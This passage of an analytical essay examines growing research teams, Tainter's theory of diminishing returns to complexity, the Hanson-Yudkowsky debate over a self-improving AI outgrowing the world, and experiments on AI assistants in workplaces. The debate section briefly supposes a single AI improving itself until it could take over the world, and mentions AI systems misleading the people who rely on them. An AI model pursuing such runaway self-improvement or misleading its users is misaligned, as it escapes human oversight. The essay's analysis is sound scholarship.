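The economist Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, offers an explanation for the larger teams. Nobody is born at the frontier of knowledge, and the more people have discovered, the longer it takes to get there. Inventors can study longer, which leaves them less time to invent, or they can learn a narrower field and rely on colleagues for the rest. For example, the microprocessor began as Ted Hoff's idea, but neither Hoff nor Stan Mazor, who developed it with him, knew how to turn the design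 into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person in the world who knew how.

Jones tested this on 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999, using public records to find the ages of about 55,000 inventors. The average team grew from 1.73 to 2.33 inventors, with increases in all 36 technological categories. Among people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors working alone also became less likely to switch fields between patents. The inventors whose ages Jones could find were not a random sample, though controlling for the differences had little effect. Teams have kept growing, and PatentWorld's *The collaborative turn and team size effects on quality* puts the average at 3.2 inventors in 2025.

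Teams are larger and inventors more specialized in fields where each patent rests on a longer chain of earlier patents, but inventors in those fields are no older when they first patent. Jones attributes the similar ages to career choice. If one field required many more years of study for the same income, people would choose another, so inventors in difficult fields study for about as long as inventors in other fields and learn a narrower part of the subject.

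Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research more directly in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. The density of computer chips has doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law, but doubling it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The growth rate has held steady, so each researcher now contributes about an eighteenth as much to it. Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in every industry, product and group of firms they examined. According to a summary by Zender, research productivity in the whole US economy has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

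None of these studies measures coordination costs on their own. The table shows how each measure should change if there were more to learn, and how it should change if coordination costs rose.

| Measure | If there is more to learn | If coordination becomes more expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | Rises | Falls |
| Patents per inventor | Falls | Rises |
| Age at first invention | Rises | May rise, as people learn to manage without colleagues |
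| Researchers needed to double chip density | Rises | Rises |

Larger teams are, if anything, a sign that coordination has become easier. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), a study of more than 65 million papers, patents and software products, lists better communication technology among the usual explanations for larger teams, alongside specialization and harder problems. But easier coordination alone would give inventors less reason to study for longer, and Jones found that they now start later and work in larger teams. This points to harder problems, although growing markets for inventions could also make longer study worthwhile. The chip figure would rise in either case. If researchers now spend half their week in meetings, that would explain a factor of two, and chips would still need nine times as many researchers for other reasons.

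Innovation can continue even as research productivity falls. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* argues this, and Bloom and colleagues themselves attribute steady growth to increases in research effort that offset the fall. But the supply of researchers is limited. Tainter cites the economist F. M. Scherer, who noted that if research spending has to grow by 4 or 5 percent a year to raise productivity by 2 percent, everyone will eventually have to be a scientist. AI could remove that limit by doing the work of additional scientists, though it would need chips and electricity.

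The burden of knowledge may also be lighter than Jones suggests. *Against the burden of knowledge*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people do not have to learn all earlier knowledge to create something new. For example, nobody needs to master the geometrical algebra of the ancient Greeks now that symbolic algebra does the same job more simply. But Jones's data suggest that such simplifications have not kept up with the growth of knowledge, at least in patented technology up to 1999.

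### Objections to the theory

Tainter admitted that he could not test the theory with numbers, because none of the ancient societies that collapsed kept records detailed enough to show what its complexity cost or achieved. He instead used case studies to see whether the theory helps to explain events. Lindsey (2023), in *The possible relevance of Joseph Tainter*, finds the theory persuasive but calls its central idea "so abstract as to defy rigorous quantification". This leaves a risk of circular reasoning, since anyone who already knows that a state collapsed can find some army or ministry that had become too expensive.

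Rome also suffered a plague that began in 165 or 166 and killed between a quarter and a third of the people in some areas, and between 235 and 284 it had at least 27 recognized emperors and at least twice as many usurpers. Tainter does not deny that such events mattered, but he argues that every society faces disasters and that historians need to explain why Rome became less able to survive them. He points out that the eastern half of the empire, which had similar institutions, outlived the western half. By his account, the West had a third of the East's budget and a northern frontier more than twice as long to defend. This fits his theory, because the East could more easily afford its complexity, but it fits the older explanation equally well, because the West also faced more invaders.

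A third objection is that new energy or technology can keep raising the return on complexity. Tainter accepts that it can, but expects returns to start falling again each time. Lindsey replies that since the industrial revolution, steam power, fossil fuels and economic growth have repeatedly supplied what Rome could get only by conquest, so falling returns in one activity need not lead to overall decline. Tainter told McKenzie that when oil reached $140 a barrel during the 2008 financial crisis, he feared the end might be near, because he did not foresee that fracking would ease the shortage. His theory does not predict when the next improvement will come or how large it will be, so it cannot rule out that AI will raise returns again.

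### Two opposite predictions about AI

Tainter does not appear to have written or spoken about AI himself, and other people have applied his theory to it. In the long interview with McKenzie in 2025, he discussed chips, mobile phones, fracking and renewable energy, but not AI, and said that technology was not his field.

On the optimistic view, AI makes complexity cheaper. Modern states and companies spend much of the money that goes to complexity on people who process information, such as accountants, lawyers and managers. Lindsey notes that managers and professionals have grown from around 10 percent of the US workforce in 1900 to roughly 35 percent. If AI can do much of their work for less, a society can add more specialists and rules before the costs outweigh the benefits. AI uses a great deal of energy rather than supplying it, but Tainter allowed that a technical innovation, as well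 as a new energy source, could raise the returns on complexity for a time.

The pessimistic view is that people will create more complexity until they have used up the saving. Haldar's *The Complexity Ratchet* describes how this could happen. Spreadsheets made elaborate financial arrangements so easy to create that companies needed more accountants to keep track of them, although many people had expected spreadsheets to wipe out accountancy. Haldar also suspects that bills in the US Congress would not run to thousands of pages without word processors. In a company, AI can produce code faster than colleagues can review it.

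These are examples, not measurements. Haldar guesses that spreadsheets multiplied the number of accountants by 10 or even 100, which is almost certainly far too high. Haldar is also arguing that people will still have jobs, not warning of collapse. Haldar acknowledges the obvious objection that AI might manage the new complexity by itself. Few people would then be needed, as happened in farming, where machines do most of the work and there is a limit to how much anyone can eat. Haldar thinks accountancy is the better comparison, because financial structures have no such limit, but admits that nobody knows yet.

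Haldar's argument is close to Tainter's but differs about the cause. Haldar argues that people build complicated things because new tools make it easy. In *Energy, complexity, and sustainability*, Tainter (2011) rejects a similar account of history, in which surplus energy allowed societies to become complex if they chose to. He argues that societies usually became complex to solve problems, and then had to find the resources. If he is right, cheap AI will add complexity mainly where there are unsolved problems that more rules or specialists might fix, though this isn't much of a restriction because there are always unsolved problems.

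A different pessimistic argument is that AI itself is the expensive addition that brings little benefit. *How AI Is A Sign Of Collapse*, on the blog indi.ca, relies on a Goldman Sachs analyst's complaint that eighteen months of generative AI had produced no transformative application, despite plans to spend over a trillion dollars on infrastructure. AI systems can now do far more than they could then, so the argument needs new evidence.

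### What would happen to a rulebook

Regulation is a good place to compare the two predictions, because the people who write rules are usually not the ones who pay to follow them. Suppose that a government regulates working hours in hospitals, and that the company from earlier sections has to build those rules into its scheduling program. The benefit of the rules rises until there are 100 of them and then falls, as rules begin to conflict and managers plan rotas around the rules instead of the patients. With $n$ rules, and a cost of $c$ for complying with each one, the net benefit in millions of dollars a year is

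$$N = 2n - \frac{n^2}{100} - c\,n.$$

The first two terms give the same curve as the state with 50, 100 and 150 officials. Complying with a rule costs 0.4 at first, and AI then halves this to 0.2. All these numbers are invented.

| Case | Rules | Benefit | Cost of complying | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80 | 96 | 32 | 64 |
| With AI, same rules | 80 | 96 | 16 | 80 |
| With AI, best number of rules | 90 | 99 | 18 | 81 |
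| With AI, rules up by 64 percent | 131 | 90 | 26 | 64 |
| With AI, twice as many rules | 160 | 64 | 32 | 32 |

AI raises the best number of rules, as the optimists predict, but only from 80 to 90. Nearly all the gain comes from following the existing rules more cheaply. Cheaper compliance doesn't stop rules from interfering with each other, and even if compliance were free, the best number would be only 100.

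If the number of rules grows by 64 percent, the gain disappears, even though hospitals still spend less on compliance than before. A fall in compliance spending would therefore not prove the optimists right. If the number of rules doubles, hospitals spend as much as they did at the start and get half the net benefit.

Cheaper compliance alone would not cause this. A regulator who counted the cost of compliance would stop at 90 rules, and one who ignored it completely would have 100 both before and after AI. Regulators would go further only if they overlooked the harm that new rules do to old ones. That could easily happen if several agencies write rules without consulting each other, or if every accident leads to a new rule and nobody repeals any. Cheap drafting would make both more likely. Tainter describes a similar pattern in Rome, where emperors dealt with one emergency after another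 while farmers bore the total cost.

The amount of work left for people depends on the number of rules as well as on how much of the work AI can do. If any two rules can conflict, 80 rules make 3,160 pairs and 160 rules make 12,720, by the same formula that Brooks used for programmers. Suppose that lawyers had to settle 5 percent of the pairs among 80 rules, or 158 cases, and that AI reduces this to 1 percent. They would have 32 cases left, and their numbers would shrink as farmers' did. If there were 160 rules instead, they would have 127 cases, so doubling the rulebook would cancel most of a fivefold improvement in the software.

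Governments could also use AI to find rules they no longer need. Lindsey hopes that new technology will let rich societies shed excess complexity gradually, without a collapse. In the example, cutting the rulebook from 160 rules to 90 would raise the net benefit from 32 to 81, a larger gain than AI produced by making compliance cheaper. But Tainter told McKenzie that he knew of only one complex society that had survived by simplifying, the Byzantine Empire. After Arab conquests halved its revenue, the empire replaced its professional army with peasant militias, and most of its cities shrank to fortified hilltops.

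## The dispute over single powerful minds and connected specialists, 2008 to 2025

Tainter and the economists of the firm assumed that people could study longer, specialize or reorganize, but that nobody could redesign a worker or make a thousand copies of one. AI could make both possible. Since 2008, writers on AI have argued over whether its power will come mainly from better individual minds or from many parties combining specialized knowledge.

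### Can one project outgrow the rest of the world?

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this on a shared blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself so fast that it soon overtakes everyone else. Yudkowsky thought a single project could produce such an AI, perhaps within weeks. Hanson agreed that AI could speed up growth across the world economy but doubted that one project could pull far ahead of the others.

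Yudkowsky started from the fact that people have accumulated science and technology for thousands of years without changing the brain that does the work. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be different, because each improvement would make it better at finding the next one. He compared this to interest on a bond. If the owner spends the interest every year, total earnings $y$ grow in a straight line. If the owner reinvests it, growth depends on how much has already built up:

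$$y = m\,t \qquad\text{becomes}\qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = m\,y, \quad\text{so}\quad y = y_0\,e^{mt}.$$

Yudkowsky did not think anyone could calculate an AI's growth this way, and he knew that the feedback can die out. EURISKO, an early AI program, could revise its own rules of thumb, including its rules for revising rules, but after a while it stopped finding useful changes. He expected a self-improving AI either to stall as EURISKO did or to grow explosively, because only a narrow range of conditions would produce steady growth that people could follow.

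Hanson replied that an AI improving on its own would give up the division of labor. He argued that futurists tend to imagine self-sufficient units like the small tribes in which humans evolved, although modern wealth comes from trade among specialists worldwide. His main example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But its tools did not make it radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

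A simple calculation shows where the two disagree. Suppose a project produces a share $s$ of the improvements it uses and gets the rest from other people. If an AI makes the project's own work $k$ times as productive, its progress speeds up by a factor of

$$1 + s\,(k-1).$$

A project that produces 1 percent of what it uses speeds up by only 9 percent when it becomes ten times as productive, while one that produces 90 percent speeds up by a factor of 9.1. Trade therefore keeps projects close together when gains in capability are moderate. But if the AI makes the first project a thousand times as productive, it speeds up elevenfold.

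The argument therefore depended on how much a few insights could improve an AI. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture (its basic design) from its content (the mass of detailed knowledge it contains). Twenty insights into architecture that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would together make it about a million times as effective. Hanson thought even this gain would be far too small for one AI to take over the world, and he saw no sign of such a series of insights in AI research. He thought most successes came from cheaper hardware and from combining many small contributions.

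Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw the AI that companies later built. Large language models owe much of their ability to an enormous body of human writing, which supports Hanson's emphasis on content, and several rival companies have stayed fairly close together. But Hanson had also expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before any single module could pass for human in conversation, and instead single general models came first. Yudkowsky had little hope for neural networks, on which all these models rely.

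### Faster, better or more numerous

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could surpass people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can solve problems that people in practice cannot. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system in many fields. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom thought any of the three could eventually develop the others, so they differ mainly in what they can do at first.

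In the formula $Y = A\,n^{\gamma}$, speed and quality both raise $A$, the output of one member working alone. A collective can improve by adding members, which raises $n$, or by organizing them better, which raises $\gamma$. Adding members increases neither capability nor coordination capacity. If a company runs a million copies of an AI that works as well as an average employee, it has more labor, but no copy is smarter and the group is no better organized.

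Coordination determines how much extra copies of a capable worker add to output, and there is more to gain from coordinating them well as copying becomes cheaper. With a scaling exponent of 0.8, a million copies produce about 63,000 times as much as one. With an exponent of 0.9, they produce about 251,000 times as much, roughly four times the output at 0.8.

The three forms also suit different tasks. Someone who worked ten times faster could find a fact on the internet about ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once might find it only slightly sooner than one. A group needs work it can divide, and it loses time to communication. *Superintelligence 5* therefore suggests that a single fast system could do anything a comparable group can. This argument overlooks knowledge that is spread among different people. A programmer who has never seen how a hospital ward fills its shifts cannot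 find out by thinking a hundred times faster, and has to ask the nurse or watch the ward.

### Drexler's market of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation or engineering design, rather than a single mind. Some of these services coordinate others, and some develop new ones. AI research also consists of tasks, so AI can speed them up one by one. This creates a feedback loop like Yudkowsky's, but it runs through an entire research industry and does not require any system to rewrite itself.

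Drexler was writing mainly about safety. He wanted to show that people could use superhuman abilities without building an independent agent with its own goals. Translation is his clearest example. A superb translator needs to know a lot about history, psychology and chemistry, but the job is still to turn one text into another. He argued that agents able to transform themselves would add little to a world that already had such services, and would probably arrive later.

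Drexler's picture resembles an economy of specialists, but language models have turned out more general than it suggests. One model can translate, explain employment law and write software, and developers can fit it to a role with instructions or some further training. This changes what coordination has to achieve. At the scheduling company, the lawyer's knowledge of the rules on working hours and the programmers' knowledge of their programming language are both largely written down, so one model can hold both without a meeting to bring them together. The model still lacks the nurse's tacit knowledge and anything the company has never recorded.

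### Why humans overtook chimpanzees

Both sides looked for lessons in how humans built an industrial economy, since no other species has done so. According to the culture argument, humanity owes its power mainly to accumulated knowledge and cooperation. Hunter-gatherers had much the same brains as people today, but far less control over nature. Since then, humans have built up tools and knowledge, and far more people now share what they know.

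Hanson thought that culture could also explain the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Language let humans pass on their knowledge more precisely, and free hands let them make more use of it. Culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of it, so a modest difference between two species could grow into an enormous one. If so, nobody needs to assume that humans have an especially powerful brain design.

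The argument implies that an AI slightly smarter than any person should have less of an advantage over humans than the first talking humans had over other apes, because it would face a civilization that already pools its knowledge. Similarly, a single human in the wild could not overpower a band of chimpanzees, despite being smarter.

Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought the same history suggested that fairly small changes to a mind can have huge effects. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, and its prefrontal cortex about six times, yet chimpanzees cannot do science even when someone patiently explains it to them. He also objected that every study of economic growth concerns people with ordinary human brains, and so cannot show what would happen if the brain itself improved.

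Over the past ten thousand years, human brains barely changed while output rose enormously, so knowledge and cooperation must be able to multiply what minds of a given quality produce. But history includes no comparable period in which brains improved while culture stood still, so the culture argument does not establish that smarter minds would add little. Comparing humans with chimpanzees cannot settle this, because the two species differ in both brains and culture. Bostrom pointed to the skills of isolated hunter-gatherer bands as evidence that the individual human brain matters a great deal, but even those bands inherited language, fire and tools from earlier generations.

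The strongest reply accepts that culture made humans powerful and treats this as a reason to expect more from AI. People pass on knowledge slowly, through speech, writing and years of teaching. According to *Superintelligence 5*, owners could copy digital minds at will, the copies could share goals, and some kinds of AI could share memories directly. Drexler noted that the developers of self-driving cars can already pool experience from millions of miles of driving a day. If 10,000 copies of an AI planned hospital rotas, they would together gain more than 27 years of experience every day.

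This reply shows that AIs could cooperate better than people, but not that they will. Today's models do not automatically learn from each other's work, so developers have to collect the experience and train on it. Copies also know the same things and tend to make the same mistakes, so grouping them does not combine different kinds of knowledge. Sharing source code is not enough to create trust between AIs either, since each would have to verify that the code it sees actually controls the other. Researchers have since begun to measure how well groups of agents work together.

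Yudkowsky himself expected AIs of different designs to have trouble trading knowledge. He wrote that two such systems might each form a concept of an apple but would in effect think in different languages. Hanson expected commercial developers to overcome this by adopting common standards. The reply is therefore most convincing for copies of one model inside one organization. It is weaker for agents of competing firms, because the firms may use different models and have reasons to keep secrets.

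If the reply is right, it also weakens the case for capability as the main driver. AIs that cooperate extremely well could transform the economy even if each were no smarter than a competent person.

### A country of geniuses and a firm of copies

In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He imagined millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works many times faster than a person. But he thought there would be limits on what they could do immediately. Economists ask how much output one more worker or machine would add, and Amodei proposed asking the same about intelligence.

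The answer depends on what a task needs besides intelligence. Cells take time to grow, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits slow things down. Amodei guessed that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, a roughly tenfold speed-up. As in the 100-day project, the work that nobody speeds up limits the total gain. AI would also help build better AI, but he expected diminishing returns to soften the effect. In a follow-up essay reported by Fortune (2026), he wrote that powerful AI might arrive within one to two years.

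Amodei's country relies on coordination more than its name suggests. He assumed that the copies could work separately or together, much as human collaborators do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel focused on this collective side in *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (January 2025), arguing that people think too much about how smart one AI will be and too little about what a firm could do with workers it can copy.

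Such a firm could duplicate its best engineer, tacit knowledge included. Copies of the chief executive could follow every project and then merge what they had learned. The firm could also reproduce an entire team that worked unusually well, whereas human companies struggle to transfer a successful culture even to their own branch offices. Patel used Coase's theory to predict much larger firms, because copies of one mind would communicate so easily. But he did not think that one firm would necessarily absorb the whole economy, since an organization still needs profits and losses to judge whether its plans are any good.

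Patel's firm is a thought experiment, and it assumes away most of the obstacles that economists identified. Its managers have almost unlimited attention, its workers have no careers to protect, and tacit knowledge is as easy to copy as a file. The firm also depends on capability, because someone must build a brilliant AI engineer before the firm can copy it. If such a firm outgrew its rivals, capability would have made that growth possible, but its extent would have depended on coordination.

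In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI, disagreed with the many AI companies that expect their largest contribution to come from automated research. Erdil and Barnett pointed out that research employs a small part of the workforce and that private research spending explains only a minor share of measured productivity growth. Other sources of growth, such as giving each worker more equipment, matter more.

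They also argued that automating research completely would be harder than it looks, because scientists run laboratories, handle equipment and manage projects that last for years. An AI that could do all of this could probably do most other jobs too, so there would not be a long period in which AI did only research. On this view, AI changes the economy mainly by adding to the supply of ordinary labor, which raises $n$ rather than $A$ or $\gamma$. The weak point is the estimate of what research contributes. Firms benefit from each other's ideas without paying for all of them, and figures based on each firm's spending can easily miss this benefit.

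Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubted that any of this would happen quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguished between the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organizations. They expected adoption to take decades. Their main precedent was electricity. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. Large gains came only after owners redesigned the buildings and reorganized the work around many small motors, which took about forty years.

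Narayanan and Kapoor also used a version of the culture argument, arguing that modern people differ little from ancient people biologically but are far more powerful because of their knowledge and tools, and that they could use AI as one more tool. However, slow adoption is not always a failure of coordination, since a hospital that waits for proof that a diagnostic program is safe may be coordinating well.

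The precedent of electricity also depends on old organizations having to change. A new firm staffed mostly by AI would have no old factory to rebuild, and if it could take customers from existing companies, it would not need to persuade anyone to reorganize. Taking customers would be much easier in software than in medicine, where a new firm needs licenses, buildings and the trust of patients.

### AI that connects what people know

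In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and two coauthors argued that the debate had started from the wrong picture of AI. They described a large model as a way for people to use information that other people have gathered, rather than as an intelligent agent, and compared it to writing, markets and bureaucracies. A price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, a government's categories condense millions of lives into a few statistics, and a model condenses an enormous amount of human writing. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly drawing on thousands of earlier applicants.

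If this is right, a single model's capability comes partly from coordination, because the model combines knowledge that was once dispersed. But a model does not do everything that a price does. The price of tin rises soon after a mine closes, whereas a model trained before the closure has no information about it unless a user provides it or the model looks up the news. Farrell and colleagues also note that models tend to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or new ones. A model is therefore most likely to lack the knowledge of particular places and moments that Hayek thought so important.

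They also argued that making models larger would not turn them into intelligent agents. That claim has become harder to defend, since AI agents now carry out long tasks with little supervision. But a model can be an agent and still get most of its knowledge from others, as a scientist does.

The two drivers might also take effect at different times. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, compares three possible sequences. In one, AI changes little until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligent agents. In another, increasingly able AI first speeds up many industries. In the third, called "epistemics first", AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before any superintelligent agent exists.

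Forethought leans toward expecting these changes in reasoning and coordination to come early. Technologies rarely improve all at once, so AI should become good enough to change society before it becomes superintelligent, and existing systems already seem close to that point. The changes might eventually matter as much as literacy or liberal democracy. They could also go badly if the AI systems people rely on mislead them.

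Even if coordination came first, capability could still cause most of the growth. This would happen if AI helped governments and companies make better decisions for a few years and superintelligent agents then multiplied output a hundredfold. But the earlier change could affect how well people handled the later one, for instance by making it easier for rival companies to agree on a slower pace. Forethought also thinks that people can influence the order by investing more in tools for reasoning and coordination and deploying them sooner. It is more confident that the order matters than that coordination will come first.

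## Experiments with AI in jobs and teams, 2023 to 2026

Companies often give AI to some workers before others, which lets researchers measure its effects instead of predicting them. AI might pass on what other people know, make it easier to work with them, or just make each worker faster.

The experiments before 2025 predate AI agents and tested assistants that suggest text or answer questions, leaving a person to decide what to do with the output. Two projects from 2026, one at Google and one led from Stanford, tested agents that can act by themselves.

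### Passing skilled workers' answers to novices

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a Fortune 500 company. About 1,300 of them got an AI assistant, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*. During chats with customers, it suggested replies that workers could use or ignore. The technology was old by today's standards. The tool was based on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and the chats went back to the autumn of that year, according to a summary of the paper by Business Data Solutions (2026). The company introduced the tool in stages, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with those still waiting.

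Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that workers with an AI tool resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average, and that beginners gained the most. Their 2023 working paper put the gain at 34 percent for novices and less skilled workers, with almost none for experienced and highly skilled ones. The published version reported that the best workers became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

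The tool was trained on past conversations, including those of the most productive workers, and there is some evidence that it passed on their methods. Workers kept part of their improvement when the tool was down, which would not happen if it had only saved them typing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report that the gains were largest for moderately rare problems. A single worker seldom sees such a problem, but it comes up often enough across the company for the tool to learn the answer.

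Some of this knowledge was probably tacit. A skilled worker may not be able to explain how to calm an angry customer, but a model can learn from the recorded conversations. The nurse at the scheduling company leaves no such record of how she spots a bad rota.

It is less clear whether the tool made it easier to work together. Customers asked to speak to a manager less often, but Garicano's model predicts this whenever workers find it easier to learn, even if referring a problem is as hard as before. Support workers also deal with most customers alone, so there is little teamwork to observe. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of a similar assistant at Alibaba, reports a survey in which 77 percent of workers agreed that the assistant's suggestions made them faster and two thirds agreed that the suggestions improved quality.

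### One person with AI against a pair without it

At the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, commercial staff and technical staff from research normally develop products together. Executives complained that the two departments struggled to find time to meet and that their different cultures got in the way. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could help. Between May and July 2024, they ran one-day online workshops in which employees developed ideas for real problems in their own business units.

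The analysis covers 791 employees. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Every pair had one technical and one commercial member. Experts scored the 550 proposals without knowing who had used AI. The table gives each group's average quality, measured in standard deviations above the average for people working alone without AI.

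| Who wrote the proposal | Proposals | Average quality | Share in the top 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people without AI | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it. When working alone without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. These people had not spoken to anyone from the other department, so the missing perspective must have come from the model. Staff who rarely developed products, working alone with AI, scored about as well as pairs without AI that included someone with more experience of the task.

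Pairs' proposals also changed with AI. Those written without it clustered at the technical and commercial ends of the scale, perhaps because the more influential member got their way, while those written with it were more evenly spread. AI may have helped the two members combine their views, or each may have arrived with a more balanced view.

A second person added 0.24 without AI and only 0.02 with it. If AI had mainly improved the way two people work together, the second person should have added more with AI. The drop has a standard error of about 0.17, by a rough calculation from the published standard errors, so it could be due to chance. But the experiment provides no evidence that AI made teamwork more valuable on average.

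The very best proposals seem to tell a different story, because pairs with AI reached the top 10 percent about twice as often as individuals with AI. But a pair uses two people's time. If two people with AI worked separately, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one reached the top 10 percent would be

$$1-(1-0.077)^2 \approx 0.148,$$

which is almost the same as the pair's 15 percent. The company would then have to recognize the better proposal, and people with AI were worse at a similar task. Each participant or pair first produced five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37 percent of the time for participants with AI.

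The proposals written with AI were more than twice as long as those from individuals without it, and their length may have impressed the experts. The workshop also put the two departments in the same online meeting at a set time. This removed one of the coordination problems the executives had complained about, so the workshop could not test whether AI would have solved it.

### Less time on email, as much time in meetings

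Microsoft worked with 66 large firms to test its Microsoft 365 Copilot during the product's first year. Copilot can summarize emails and meetings, draft text, and find information in a user's files. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a randomly chosen half of 7,137 office workers received access for six months between September 2023 and October 2024. The researchers, from Microsoft and Harvard Business School, had detailed records of what workers did in Microsoft's software but could not see the content.

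The table shows the estimated effect on people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks because they had been given access. Document times run from creation to completion and include nights and weekends.

| Activity | Average before, hours | Change with regular use, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Email, per week | 11.7 | −3.6 |
| Video meetings, per week | 5.2 | +0.2, not significant |
| Finishing a document without coauthors | 158 | +1, not significant |
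| Finishing a document with coauthors | 288 | −73 |

Across everyone who received access, including people who hardly used it, the saving on email was 1.3 hours a week.

Dillon and colleagues conclude that workers changed the parts of their work that they could change alone. A worker can read email differently without consulting anyone, but shortening meetings requires colleagues to agree. Another possible explanation is that AI saved time in meetings and people used that time to do more in them, but the types of meeting hardly changed, which counts against this explanation.

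They distinguish changes that need coordination from changes that don't, which is a separate question from whether AI reduced coordination costs. Email is itself a coordination cost, and regular users answered about as many threads as before in 31 percent less time. Total time on email and video meetings fell by about a fifth, from about 17 hours a week. In Becker and Murphy's terms, this is a fall in $\lambda$, although each worker achieved it alone by reading and writing faster.

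The saving on documents with coauthors is a further hint that AI helped people work together. Copilot can show a writer what colleagues have changed and what remains to be done. But only 1,910 workers provided data on such documents, and nobody measured the quality of the documents.

The experiment was a weak test of whether AI can change meetings, because few colleagues had access. For half of the workers, fewer than 12 percent of close colleagues had Copilot. For the other half, the average was 37 percent, and the effects did not differ significantly between the two groups. Employers seem to matter more than workers' earlier habits. The firm a worker belonged to explained about 26 percent of the variation in use, while earlier habits explained about 12 percent. Where use was high, workers were more likely to use Copilot in meetings, perhaps because it is more useful there when colleagues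 have it too.

### Programmers who worked in smaller groups

Programmers' online activity shows who works with whom. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) uses data on 187,489 open-source developers. When GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code, went on general release in June 2022, GitHub gave it free to maintainers of highly ranked projects. Developers just above and just below the ranking cutoff should be similar in other ways, so comparing them can show the effect of free access.

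Developers with access to AI shifted toward coding and away from project management, such as reviewing contributions and answering requests. Project management fell by 24.9 percent, according to MIT Sloan, and the shift lasted for the two years of the study. It was larger among less able developers. *How AI Is Redefining Managerial Roles*, from the American Association for Physician Leadership, reports that developers with access also worked in smaller groups on nearly all activities and were less likely to ask managers or peers for help.

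Less time on project management might look like a fall in coordination costs, but an economic model in the paper suggests otherwise. In the model set out by Hoffmann and colleagues, developers divide their effort between coding, $c$, and project management, $m$. If $p_c$ and $p_m$ are the costs of doing one unit of each, the best mix satisfies

$$\frac{m}{c} = \frac{\beta_m}{\beta_c}\left(\frac{p_c}{p_m}\right)^{\sigma}.$$

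Here $\beta_m$ and $\beta_c$ are the weights that developers give to management and coding, and $\sigma$ measures how readily they replace one with the other. The model represents Copilot as a fall in $p_c$, the cost of coding. If $\sigma = 1$ and this cost falls by 25 percent, the ratio of management to coding also falls by 25 percent, even though the cost of management is unchanged. The ratio would have risen if AI had reduced the cost of management by more than the cost of coding.

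In this model, greater coding capability is enough to explain the shift. But the model leaves out that developers do not choose all of their management work, much of which arrives as requests from strangers. It also cannot show what an assistant for project management would do, because the Copilot of 2022 completed code and did not answer those requests.

### Does AI replace colleagues or help people work with them?

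Hoffmann and colleagues argue that work that once required communication "can now be done without any interaction at all". This suggests a rival reading of all the experiments so far, in which AI supplies knowledge that people used to get from colleagues. People then need less coordination, but the remaining coordination is no easier. *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024), a report on another randomized experiment, has a similar conclusion in its title.

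Under both readings, Becker and Murphy's model predicts higher output per person, but the best team size changes in opposite directions. In the earlier example, one person produced 10 alone, $\theta$ was 0.5, and the best team had 100 members with a net output of 50 each. Suppose AI triples what one person can produce and gives everyone much of a specialist's knowledge, so that specialization adds less to output and $\theta$ falls to 0.3. The best team shrinks to about 62 people, and net output per person rises to about 72. If AI instead halves coordination costs, the best team grows to 400 people, and net output per person rises to 100.

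The rival reading fits the results well at Procter & Gamble, where a second person added less once both had AI, and among programmers, who turned to fewer people. It fits the results for office workers poorly, because they kept up the same email conversations in less time and finished shared documents sooner.

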